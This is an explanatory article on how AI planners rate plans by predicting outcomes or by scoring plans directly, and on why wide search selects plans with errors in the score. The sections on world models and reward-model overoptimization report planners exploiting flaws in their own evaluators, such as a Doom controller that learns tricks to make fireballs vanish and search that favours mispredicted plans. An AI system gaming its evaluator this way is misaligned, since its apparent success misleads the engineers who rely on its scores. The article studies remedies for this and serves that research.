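# Predicting consequences versus scoring plans directly: how planners evaluate plans and where they can be exploited

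## What is the difference between predicting a plan's consequences and scoring it directly?

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that compares possible courses of action, or plans, and picks one to carry out. Robots, self-driving cars and chess programs contain planners, which need a way to rate a plan before trying it. A planner can predict the plan's outcome and then judge that outcome, or it can score the plan directly without predicting the outcome.

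A delivery robot at a depot can carry a parcel through a park or along a street. Its designers award 20 points for a delivery and subtract 1 point for every minute of the trip. The street takes 7 minutes. The park takes 4 if the far gate is open. If the gate is shut, the robot has to turn back and use the street, and the trip takes 14 minutes in total.

Suppose the robot's software predicts a 20% chance that the gate is shut. The park route then has an 80% chance of a 4-minute delivery, which scores 16 points, and a 20% chance of a 14-minute delivery, which scores 6. Its average score is 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 6 = 14. The street route scores 20 − 7 = 13, so the robot goes through the park.

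A second robot scores each route directly, without forecasting gates or minutes. Its makers used records of past deliveries to fit a function that takes the address, the hour and a route and returns one number. The park scores 14 and the street scores 13, so this robot also takes the park. However, only the first robot contains the 20% estimate, which an engineer could look up and check.

### The parts of a planner

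Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which programs learn from numerical rewards. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is, what time it is, and whether the gate is open. A *reward* is the number of points earned in one step, and it can be negative, like the points lost for each minute. A *plan* is a sequence of actions the planner could carry out, or a rule it could follow for choosing actions as the situation unfolds, usually called a *policy*. The *horizon* is how many steps ahead the planner predicts or counts rewards.

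The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows the effect on a row of five cells with a reward of 1 for entering the last one. At γ = 0, only the final step into that cell has any value, so a program two cells away gets no guidance. At γ = 1, a program in the middle cell gets the same total whether it heads straight for the goal or moves away first and comes back. At γ = 0.9, moving toward the goal is worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81 from one, two and three cells away, so the shortest path has the highest value.

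The *world model*, M, predicts what would happen if the planner carried out a plan. It can be a set of known rules, as in chess, or a neural network trained on recordings. The states need not be physical. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews world models for software agents that run on language models. For these agents, the state may be a webpage or a terminal, and the world model predicts the text that would come back after a click or a command.

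The *values*, U, are a function that rates an outcome or state. Designers can write this function by hand, like the robot's table of points, or train it.

*Search* means looking for a plan with a high score. The cross-entropy method, a widely used search procedure, starts with random action sequences, keeps the best ones, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) examines a version that draws 300 sequences and keeps 30 in each of 30 rounds, for a total of 9,000 candidate plans per search.

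### Two formulas

For a plan p in a given starting state, the two designs are:

score(p) = U(M(p))

score(p) = G(p)

The first line describes a *consequence-predicting planner*. When the world is uncertain, M(p) is a set of possible outcomes with probabilities, and U(M(p)) is their average value, which is how the first robot got 14. The second line describes a *direct scorer*. G may be a very large and complex network, but none of its steps has to produce a predicted outcome.

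Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, use the first formula with costs in place of points, applying a cost function to the last state that a world model predicts. Because M and U are separate, they could keep the world model and change only how its predictions were scored. In their TwoRoom task, a wall with a doorway divides the space, so a spot just across the wall from the goal is a long walk from it despite being close. The cross-entropy method solved 84% of the problems when it scored predicted end states by their distance to the goal in the world model's internal coordinates. It solved all of them when it used the same world model but scored those states with a learned estimate of the remaining travel cost.

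The same separation lets engineers reuse one world model for different goals. Murphy counts this as the advantage of planning at decision time: engineers can train the world model on data without any rewards in it and later plan for whatever reward they like. Suppose the robot's next parcel is ice cream, worth nothing after ten minutes. The designers change one line of the points table, and the park's score drops to 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × (0 − 14) = 10 while the street's stays at 13. The first robot now takes the street. The designers can't make that edit in the second robot, which keeps giving the park 14 until someone retrains it, unless the type of parcel was already one of its inputs.

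### Why perfect versions of the two designs agree

Reinforcement learning has a standard direct scorer, and its definition ties the two designs together. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define a pair of functions. The *state-value function* V(s) is the total discounted reward that a program can expect from state s onward if it follows a given policy. The *action-value function* Q(s, a), or Q-function, is the total it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. So Q scores a plan of a particular shape: do a now, then follow the rule. The two are linked by an identity:

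Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward of the first step, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the next states the action could lead to.

The robot's numbers fit this equation with γ = 1. We assume the park gate is 2 minutes from the depot, so the robot loses 2 points getting there. If the gate is open, the robot needs 2 more minutes to make the delivery, so V = 18. If it is shut, the robot needs 12 more minutes, so V = 8. Then Q = −2 + 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 8 = 14, as before.

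The right-hand side of the identity is a consequence-predicting planner with a horizon of one step, so it needs a world model to supply the probability of each s′, while the left-hand side does not. Gammelli and colleagues explain that a program with V must look one step ahead to choose an action, while a program with Q just takes the action with the highest Q. If every quantity is exact, both sides give the same number for every action, and both programs choose the same action, except possibly when actions tie. Expanding V on the right by the same identity extends this agreement to any horizon. Perfect versions of the two designs may therefore differ in computing time, but they agree on which plan is best, and any disagreement in practice comes from errors.

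Chess allows a direct comparison of the two approaches because the rules determine the next position exactly. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of neural network for each approach. The action-value version takes a position and a legal move, estimates the chance of winning, and plays the move with the highest estimate. The state-value version rates only positions, so the program uses the rules to find the position after each legal move, then plays the move that leads to the position rated worst for the opponent. The largest action-value network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against humans. It did not search during play, but it was trained on 15.3 billion move ratings from Stockfish, a chess engine that searches far ahead.

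### Predicting a few steps, then applying a learned value

Pure prediction gets expensive quickly. Murphy gives the cost of forward search, which examines every action and every possible next state down to a fixed depth: it grows as the number of states times the number of actions, raised to the power of the depth. With 3 states and 2 actions there are 6 branches per step, and ten steps make about 60 million paths. The usual way out is a hybrid, which stops after H steps and lets a learned value function stand in for the rest:

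score = r(0) + γ · r(1) + … + γ^(H−1) · r(H−1) + γ^H · V(last predicted state)

The r terms are the rewards the planner predicts along the way. A Q-function can replace V at the end, as *DPMPC* (2026) notes, and with H = 0 only Q remains, which is a direct scorer. With a long horizon, the last term shrinks and the score comes almost entirely from predicted rewards. At γ = 0.9, the learned value has a weight of 0.59 after 5 steps and about 0.005 after 50. A flaw in V that could determine which plan is chosen at 5 steps therefore has little effect at 50, but the world model's own errors can build up over those 50 steps.

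TD-MPC2, a well-known method for controlling robots and simulated bodies, combines the two approaches. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) lists the parts of this family of methods: an encoder that turns observations into a compact internal state, a dynamics model that predicts the next such state, a reward model, a policy, and several Q-functions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), applying a Q-function at the end of the prediction lets TD-MPC2 account for distant rewards without predicting far ahead. PETS, which lacks that final term, has to predict further ahead to reach the same rewards, and its prediction errors compound along the way.

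Planners of this sort normally carry out only the first action and then plan again from the resulting state, a method called model predictive control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this replanning crucial because new observations let the controller correct its planning errors.

### Where existing systems fall

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) is close to the pure predicting end. Its planner predicts the visual features of a robot's camera view after each candidate sequence of arm movements, then picks the sequence whose prediction is closest to a picture of the goal. Among driving planners, PDM simulates each candidate path against simple forecasts of the other traffic and rates the result with hand-written rules, while WoTE uses a learned world model to predict an overhead view of the scene for each path and rates that prediction. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero are hybrids with a perfect world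 model, the rules of chess. They use it to search ahead and apply a learned evaluation to the positions they reach. At the other end, *SparseDriveV2* (2026) scores each path in a fixed vocabulary using only the path and the current sensor readings.

Some systems seem harder to classify because prediction helped to train them. In *AlpaSafe*, Wang, Guo and Shi (2026) suggest classifying a system by whether it must construct a predicted future for each candidate plan when it makes a decision. Their own path selector learned from the simulated outcomes of candidate paths, but it constructs no futures while driving, so it is a direct scorer. AlpaSafe takes 0.75 milliseconds to choose among eight paths, whereas running just one of them through the full driving simulator takes about 111 seconds.

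RFWorld, presented in Wang, Zhang and Liu's *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026), also scores plans directly. Its representation of the scene was trained to support forecasts, but it scores 1,024 paths without forecasting any of them. Whether such a network still contains an implicit world model is a separate question. Dreamer, a well-known reinforcement learning method, falls outside this distinction because it has no plans to compare. It trains its policy inside a world model, and the policy then produces each action directly.

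### Two sources of error, and why they matter

Suppose the park route is really worth 11 points, so both robots were wrong to choose it over the street at 13. The estimate of 14 could be wrong for at least two reasons. One is a *prediction error*. The gate may be shut half the time instead of 20% of the time, which makes the route worth 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 6 = 11. The other is a *value error*. The 20% may be right, and the world model may even correctly predict that the rough path to the gate will shake the parcel, but the designers left breakage out of the points table, when it should lose the robot 3 points on average.

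For a consequence-predicting planner the split is exact. Write M₀ for what the world would really do and U₀ for what outcomes are really worth:

U(M(p)) − U₀(M₀(p)) = [U(M(p)) − U(M₀(p))] + [U(M₀(p)) − U₀(M₀(p))]

The first bracket is the prediction error and the second is the value error. The misjudged gate produces a prediction error of 3 and a value error of 0, while the forgotten breakage produces the reverse. An engineer can tell the cases apart with a *substitution test*, which replaces one part with the true one. If replacing the forecast with the gate's real record lowers the score to 11, the forecast was wrong. The two errors need different fixes, because better records of the gate won't correct a score that leaves out broken parcels.

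The second robot's score is also 3 points too high, but it contains no forecast to replace. If its makers retrain it on what park trips really earned, breakage included, the new data can still correct either fault without anyone having to find out which one it was. In hybrids, the two kinds of error are harder to separate than the formula suggests. A learned V that rates the shut gate too highly makes a value error by the definition above, but the cause may be training data that misrepresented what happens after the gate, which is effectively a mistake about consequences.

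When a planner compares two routes, a 3-point error does harm only if it falls on one of them. A planner that compares 9,000 plans and keeps the one with the best score will tend to find plans whose scores are too high. On a navigation task with a wall, Tian and colleagues found that the planner's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39% after 30, while its plans' scores under the world model kept improving.

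## Why does a search for the best-scoring plan also select errors in the score?

A wide search tends to find overrated plans even if the scores are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) gave this effect its usual name, the optimizer's curse.

Suppose three routes are equally good, and the robot's estimate of each one contains a separate random error. The errors are normally distributed (a bell curve), with an average of zero and a standard deviation, or typical size, of 1 point. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning it would average out to the truth over many repetitions, but the highest of the three is on average 0.85 points too high. With ten equally good routes, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 points too high.

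*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that the estimate for the top-scoring plan can't be too low on average. If A is the plan with the highest estimate and B is the plan that is really best, then A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true worth is no higher than B's. A's error, meaning its estimate minus its true worth, is therefore at least as large as B's. B is the best plan whatever its estimate turns out to be, so its error averages zero, and A's average error must be zero or more.

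The optimizer's curse weakens as the plans' true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the gaps are 1 point, the same size as the typical error, the highest estimate is 0.54 points too high on average and belongs to the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of 3 points, the average overestimate falls to 0.07 and the best option has the highest estimate 98% of the time.

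Errors that affect all plans equally do less harm than errors that affect only some. If the world model adds a minute to the predicted time of every trip, all the scores drop but the ranking stays the same. Errors do harm when they raise one plan's score above that of a better plan.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures how much selection inflates apparent gains when language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model writes four new versions, scores them on a small set of test questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang then checked the versions on 600 other questions. With 16 test questions, the gains of first-round winners looked 9.1 percentage points larger than they were, and a statistical model of selection under noise predicted 9.0. With 64 test questions, the gains looked 3.2 points too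 large, and the model predicted 3.8. The predictions were close on average but off by several points in individual settings.

### Correcting a high score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a score as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, a probability distribution for how good plans are before anyone scores them. If true worth and error are independent and normal, the corrected score is:

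average + (score − average) × variance of true worth / (variance of true worth + variance of error)

If true worth has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1 and the error has a variance of 5, a plan that scores 6 points above average is probably worth only 1 point more than average.

When every plan has the same error variance, this correction shrinks all the scores by the same proportion, so the planner still picks the same plan but gives it a lower estimated value. *Valuing Winners* (2026) treats estimating the chosen plan's value and choosing well as separate goals, which can require different corrections.

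A search can pick a worse plan when some scores are less reliable than others. A reader's comment on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One holds 50 coins and is labeled accurately. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. In the commenter's draw, the highest of those nine labels was 60, so anyone who trusted the labels would have taken a box of 45 coins over the box of 50.

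The correction avoids this mistake. The nine labels have a variance of about 72, and the dice alone would produce 66.5, so the boxes' contents probably differ very little. The corrected estimate for the box marked 60 is about 49, so the box marked 50 is the better choice.

The correction depends on having the right variances. In the example with variances of 1 and 5, a planner that wrongly put the variance of true worth at 4 would still expect 2.7 points from a plan worth 1. A wide search can also reach plans for which the prior is wrong, and the correction doesn't help with those.

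### Dividing the error between predictions and values

The earlier formula for a consequence-predicting planner's error measured the prediction error with the planner's own values, U. Another way is to use the true values, U₀:

U(M(p)) − U₀(M₀(p)) = [U₀(M(p)) − U₀(M₀(p))] + [U(M(p)) − U₀(M(p))]

The first bracket is now the prediction error, measured in true value. The second is the value error at the predicted outcome. Both methods give the same total error but can divide it differently between prediction and valuation.

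Suppose the points table again leaves out breakage, and this time the world model doesn't predict it either. The park still scores 14 and is worth 11. The planner's own values deduct nothing for a broken parcel, so if we measure prediction error with them, the missed breakage counts as 0 and all 3 points are value error. If we measure it with the true values, the missed breakage is a prediction error of 3, and the value error is 0 because the table correctly rates the intact parcel that the world model predicted.

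Both answers are right, and the robot needs both repairs. A better forecast won't lower the score if the table deducts no points for breakage, and a better table won't lower it if the forecast doesn't include the breakage.

### The best of 1,000 plans

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if a plan's score is its true worth plus independent normal noise, selecting for a high score raises true worth and noise, on average, in proportion to their variances.

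Suppose a plan's score is the sum of its true worth, a prediction error and a value error, which are independent and normal with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 1. The variances add up to 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, so the scores have a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.45. The highest of 1,000 independent normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring of 1,000 plans scores about 3.24 × 2.45 = 7.9 points above average. On average, only a sixth of that comes from the plan's true worth, and the rest comes from the two errors.

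| Plans compared | Best score | True worth | Prediction error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 9.4 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 1.6 |

All figures are rounded averages, measured relative to the average plan. Prediction errors are typically twice as large as value errors here, but they contribute four times as much to the winning score.

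Suppose a direct scorer has a single error of variance 5. Its scores also have a variance of 6, so its highest-scoring plan out of 1,000 also scores 7.9 and is worth 1.3. The result depends only on the total error, so dividing the evaluator into two parts doesn't protect against this by itself. Predicting consequences helps if it reduces the total error or makes the errors easier to find and fix. But a direct scorer with an error variance of 3 would pick plans worth 1.6 on average, which is better than this consequence-predicting planner.

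Real options are not simply independent normal draws, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that a similar statistical model fits language models well. They treated the scores from a large reward model, a network that scores responses, as the true scores. They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences and selected responses that those models scored highly. The gain in true score grew roughly with the square root of either the amount of optimization or the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever was smaller. More search therefore stops improving the true score unless the evaluator is also trained on more data.

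In the table, searching harder always improves the chosen plan, though slowly. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score rose and then fell as optimization continued. They point out that independent normal errors can't produce that fall.

### Rare large errors and errors that favor bad plans

Searching more plans can do harm when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur far more often than they would with normally distributed errors. Suppose that, in addition to the errors above, each plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an outcome that the planner overvalues by 50 points, regardless of how good the plan is. A set of 1,000 plans contains at least one such plan 63% of the time, and the planner then picks one of them. The average worth of the chosen plan falls from 1.3 to about 0.6. With only 100 plans, it would be about 0.9, so the extra search makes the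 result worse.

The fault also makes value errors the source of most of the excess score, even though prediction errors still have the larger variance. An engineer who compared only the typical sizes of the two errors would fix the prediction errors first, although they contribute less to the excess.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied scores made up of a true worth between 0 and 1 plus an error that follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As selection becomes stricter, the average worth of the selected options rises, then falls back to the level of options picked at random. By their rule of thumb, taking the top 1% can already be counterproductive unless the correlation between score and worth is at least 0.99995.

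*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general results for errors that are independent of true worth. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true worth, the gain in true worth over a random choice approaches zero as the required score rises without limit. This is because a very high score then most likely comes from a single huge error, which is no evidence of the plan's worth. If the error has a light enough tail, as a normally distributed error does, and true worth has no upper limit, the gain grows without limit.

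Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on how good the plan is. For normal variables, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give the real share of a very high score as:

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of true worth, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is negative when worse plans tend to have more inflated scores. With a = 1, b = 5 and c = 0, the share is a sixth, as before. At c = −1 it is zero, so search doesn't find better plans. At c = −1.5 it is minus a sixth, and searching harder finds worse plans. Their proof assumes that a is larger than b, but the ratio holds whenever true worth and error are jointly normal.

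Even zero covariance between error and worth doesn't guarantee a gain. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which only mediocre plans have errors in their scores. The errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of worth, but they are so large that nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre plans. Kwa and colleagues also tested open reward models and found that the scores looked light-tailed, so they suspect that some dependence between error and worth explains the fall that Gao and colleagues saw.

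### Sampling plans and following gradients

The search method also affects how likely a planner is to find an error in the score. A planner that draws 1,000 plans at random will rarely find an error that affects one plan in a billion. A gradient method can find one because it calculates how a small change to each number in a plan would change the score, then adjusts all the numbers in the direction that raises the score fastest.

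A plan for a robot arm with 100 steps and 6 joint commands per step contains 600 numbers. Suppose the score has an error that grows steadily along one direction in this 600-dimensional space. Random plans mostly point in other directions, so their errors are relatively small. If their typical error is 1, the largest error among 1,000 random plans is about 3.2, so a planner choosing from them can't do worse than that even if it selects only for error. A plan of the same size that points exactly in the bad direction has an error of √600, or about 24.

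Following the gradient can also raise a plan's true worth. The danger is that it leads to plans unlike any on which engineers measured the evaluator's errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example that needs no random noise. A dial runs from 0 to 1, and the real result rises steadily to 100 at 0.99, then drops to 0 at 1. A straight line through zero, fitted to unlimited data, misses the drop but has a typical error of only 5.8 points.

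The line predicts the best result, 99.5, at a setting of 1, where the real result is 0. A gradient method moves directly to that setting. A search that scores ten random settings picks the highest, which is on average about 0.91, where the real result is 92. With a thousand random settings, the highest is on average about 0.999, where the real result is 10.

Training a second model on separate data wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would learn the same line. Bastani and colleagues also simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method for evaluating such programs still estimated employment gains of around 60%.

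The cross-entropy method falls between random sampling and gradients, because its repeated rounds can also carry it far from its random starting plans.

A search can reach very unusual plans without finding large errors in the score. Kwa and colleagues used a gradient-guided search to find text that a reward model would score highly. An ordinary language model would have about a 1 in 10^580 chance of writing the highest-scoring text they found, so no practical amount of sampling would have produced it, but its score was not extreme.

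Gao and colleagues compared picking the best of many samples with reinforcement learning, which changes a language model step by step to raise its score. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point. But when the two methods reached the same score from the learned reward model, their true scores were fairly similar. The true score peaked higher with reinforcement learning.

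### Finding the cause with a substitution test

Nobody knows the variances and tails in advance, but a substitution test can measure the effect of an error directly. A simulator can replace the learned world model if the task takes place in that simulator, and a game's real points can replace learned values.

The simplest version of this test keeps the chosen plan and scores it again with the true world model, the true values, or both. In the 1,000-plan example, using the true world model alone lowers the plan's score from 7.9 to 2.6, and using the true values alone lowers it to 6.6. For the robot that neither predicts breakage nor penalizes it, replacing either part alone leaves the score at 14, so testing one part at a time would miss both errors. Replacing both lowers the score to 11.

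Another version repeats the whole search with the new part, which shows how much better the planner would do. The same formulas give these averages for 1,000 plans:

| World model | Values | Score of chosen plan | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | 7.9 | 1.3 |
| True | Learned | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Learned | True | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| True | True | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Correcting the values adds only 0.1 points of true worth with the learned world model, but 0.9 with the true one. Value errors can therefore look harmless until the predictions improve, so a full test needs all four combinations of learned or true world model and uncorrected or corrected values.

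A plan's true value is often harder to obtain than its true outcome, because a robot can carry out the plan and record what happens, but people may disagree about how good the result is. Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of asking people by treating the judgments of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and training smaller models to imitate them. They could then check the large model's score at every stage of optimization. Their results show how far the smaller models depart from the large one, which may also have errors.

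## What happens when a planner searches against a learned world model?

The effect of prediction errors is easiest to see when outcomes are scored exactly. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a scene from the video game *Doom* in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, so nobody has to judge how good an outcome is. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a neural network to predict what follows each move, including whether the player dies. They then used this network in place of the game.

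The player was a small controller, a rule that turns the current state into a move. An evolutionary search tried many controllers inside the learned game and bred new ones from those that survived longest. In early runs, the search found a controller whose movements kept the monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved so that it vanished. Neither trick works in the real game.

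Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the learned game less predictable. The network drew each next state from a range of possible outcomes, and a setting called the temperature controlled how random the draws were. They trained controllers at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game:

| Temperature | Average survival in the learned game | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
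| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game did slightly worse in the real one than random play, which survives 210 steps on average. At the lowest temperature, the learned monsters never fired whatever the player did, so that controller had nothing to dodge and didn't need a trick to survive. Raising the temperature added noise, which made tricks harder to find, but too much noise made the game too hard to learn. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test in the real game to find the best temperature, because scores in the learned game fell with each increase in temperature.

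*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) found the same problem in planners that search for a sequence of actions. It compared planning to an adversarial attack on the planner's own world model. In an adversarial attack, someone adjusts a network's input until it gives a chosen wrong answer.

One of their examples is a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a world model on about half a million steps of ordinary operation, then used 10,000 gradient steps to plan a 30-hour increase in production. The resulting plan moved the valves erratically. The world model predicted a good result, but the plan broke the pressure limit in the simulator.

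In another test, the planner controlled a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. As a gradient search went on, the predicted reward stayed high while the true reward fell. The same kind of search did no harm when the planner balanced a pole on a cart, a task with a single control where the world model was already accurate after a few attempts.

### How the cross-entropy method loses a working plan

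Both studies include examples where predicted and real results differ, but neither shows how often a search finds a working plan and then replaces it with a failing one. Tian and colleagues measured this in November 2026 by carrying out the planner's current plan after every round of search. Their main example is Wall, a navigation task in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms to match a goal picture. The world model, DINO-WM, predicts visual features of the scene, and a plan is a sequence of 25 actions.

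In detail, the cross-entropy method works as follows:

1. Give each action in the sequence a normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation.
2. Draw 300 action sequences from these distributions.
3. Predict where each sequence leads, and compute its cost, which is the distance between the predicted features and those of the goal picture.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
5. Replace the old means and standard deviations with those of the 30 survivors.
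6. Repeat from step 2, and after 30 rounds return the means as the plan.

No step in this loop checks the world model's predictions against what actually happens. Step 4 can keep a sequence because it leads to the goal or because the model predicts a better outcome than the sequence would produce, and step 5 then moves the search toward it.

On 148 Wall problems, success fell from 56% after 11 rounds of search to 39% after 30, as described earlier, and then to 28% after 60. The true cost began to rise after round 11, while the predicted cost kept falling. Tian and colleagues computed both costs with the same distance formula, applied once to the predicted end of the plan and once to the real end, so the gap between them is entirely prediction error.

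They carried out 50 candidate plans from a single round and compared predicted with true costs to see what the search was selecting for. At round 10, the difference in true cost between two candidates was, on average, 85% as large as the predicted difference. At round 20, it was only 44% as large. This fits the optimizer's curse, which is stronger when options have similar values, as candidates that survive many rounds tend to.

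Tian and colleagues consider the problems that a planner's plan would have solved after at least one round of search, and define the planner's *adversarial rate* as the share of these that its final plan fails. On Wall, the search had a working plan at some point for 122 of the 148 problems (82%), but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122, a rate of 52%. They repeated the test for thirteen combinations of world model, task and search method. Besides the cross-entropy method, they used MPPI, which also samples many action sequences but averages them with weights that depend on their costs.

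| Task | Combinations tested | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wall (navigation) | 4 | 14% to 68% |
| Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | 1 | 47% |
| Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | 2 | 16% and 17% |
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | 3 | 0% to 8% |
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 2 | 7% |
| PointMaze (navigation) | 1 | 0% |

Seven combinations lost at least 14% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The two groups divide by task, with every combination on Wall, Reacher and Cube in the worse group, whichever world model or search method it used. But the world model also mattered a lot within a task. On Wall, the cross-entropy method lost 52% with DINO-WM and 14% with JEPA-WM.

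The adversarial rate probably overstates the harm, because the search has 30 chances to hit the goal and a later miss counts as a loss even if the hit was lucky. The fall from 56% to 39% doesn't have this problem, because it compares two fixed rounds. Tian and colleagues also got 56% when they chose the stopping round on separate problems, so the fall doesn't depend on picking the best round in hindsight.

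### Why the predictions don't reveal the failures

One possible safeguard is to reject plans whose predicted future looks strange. Tian and colleagues tested this on problems that the search had already solved, where each later plan either still worked or no longer did. For each warning score, they measured how often a randomly chosen failing plan scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

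The predicted cost scored 51% on Wall and 55% on Cube. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example scored 47% and 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The best of several other measures of unfamiliarity scored 56% and 63%.

These scores fail because the search favors plans whose predicted end resembles the goal image, which is an ordinary view of the scene, so the predicted ends look normal too. On the Wall task, the predicted ends of all but one of the failing plans were as close to the training data as real frames are.

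The actions themselves are a slightly better guide to which plans fail. On Wall, where failing plans often contain unusually large actions, the share of actions outside the training range identified the failing plan 63% of the time. On Cube, it did so 56% of the time, because failing plans there combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the world model mispredicts.

### Tracing the failures on Wall to wrong labels

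Tian and colleagues found that the main cause of the failures on Wall was a mismatch in the training data, which stores the agent's position alongside each video frame. In the video, an action of size 1 shifts the agent by 2 units, while the recorded position changes by just 1. DINO-WM learned both rates, so the position it predicts changes by only half as much as it should. If the goal is 10 units away, actions that add up to 10 can appear to reach it, judging by the predicted position, but actually move the agent 20 units.

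The model's error on held-out data looked normal, probably because those data had the same wrong labels. The search still exploited the fault by favoring plans with actions that were too large.

Training the model further on corrected labels raised success from 39% to 82% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. To check that the extra training wasn't responsible, Tian and colleagues repeated it with the original labels. On a set of 50 problems, success was 42% with the original labels and 84% with the corrected ones. Repairing the predictions therefore removed most of the failures, even though the search and the cost formula stayed the same.

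### Comparing the remedies

Engineers often don't know what is wrong with a world model, so Tian and colleagues also tested remedies that don't change the model. The table gives success rates for the cross-entropy method. The planner carries out a single plan except in the two rows with replanning.

| Remedy | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Limiting actions to the training range | 52% | 61% | 70% |
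| Stopping the search early | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Penalizing disagreement among five models | 61% | not tested | not tested |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| Training on corrected labels | 82% to 85% | not tested | not tested |
| Replanning | 88% | 70% | 85% |
| Replanning with the round-trip check | 89% | 81% | 87% |

Clipping actions to the allowed range helped on Wall, where the failing plans relied on large actions. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range, and clipping left the adversarial rate at 16%. Tripling the number of candidates per round didn't help on either task, with success at 45% on Wall and 59% on Cube.

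The disagreement penalty uses a group of models, called an *ensemble*, and gives a plan a worse score when their predictions for it differ. Models trained separately should agree where they have plenty of data and differ where they have little. The penalty raised success on Wall to 61%. The gain may have been limited because models trained on the same wrong labels can make the same wrong prediction.

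Tian and colleagues' own remedy is the *round-trip check*. The world model predicts states from actions, and a small second network works backward, estimating the actions that led from one state to the next. If a plan's actions add up to 10 but the predicted states look like the result of actions that add up to 5, the plan gets a penalty. The second network trains in minutes and adds at most 3.1% to the planning time.

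The check compares sums of actions because DINO-WM predicts only one state for every five actions. A step of 3 followed by a step of 1 ends in the same place as two steps of 2, so the states can't show which pair of steps the agent took. A version that tried to recover each action separately solved 64% of the Wall problems, compared with 76% for the version that used sums.

On Wall, the round-trip check cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. Success rose most with MPPI and JEPA-WM, from 56% to 94%. On Reacher, where actions don't simply add up, success rose only from 37% to 41%. The check didn't significantly help the six combinations that had rarely lost a working plan, and for one of them, JEPA-WM on PushT, success dropped from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the adversarial rate first and using the check only where the rate is high.

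### Training the world model on misleading inputs

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, changed the world model instead of the search. They also worked with DINO-WM, and first compared two searches on PointMaze. The gradient search steadily lowered the predicted distance to the goal but barely reduced the real distance. With the cross-entropy method, the two distances stayed close. Tian and colleagues later got a matching result on PointMaze, where their cross-entropy search lost none of the 50 problems it had solved. But their results on Wall show that sampling plans doesn't protect a planner on every task.

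As a first remedy, Agrawal and colleagues ran the gradient search, carried out the resulting plans in a simulator, and trained the model on what happened. This didn't improve gradient planning, even though it should have corrected the model in the places the search visits.

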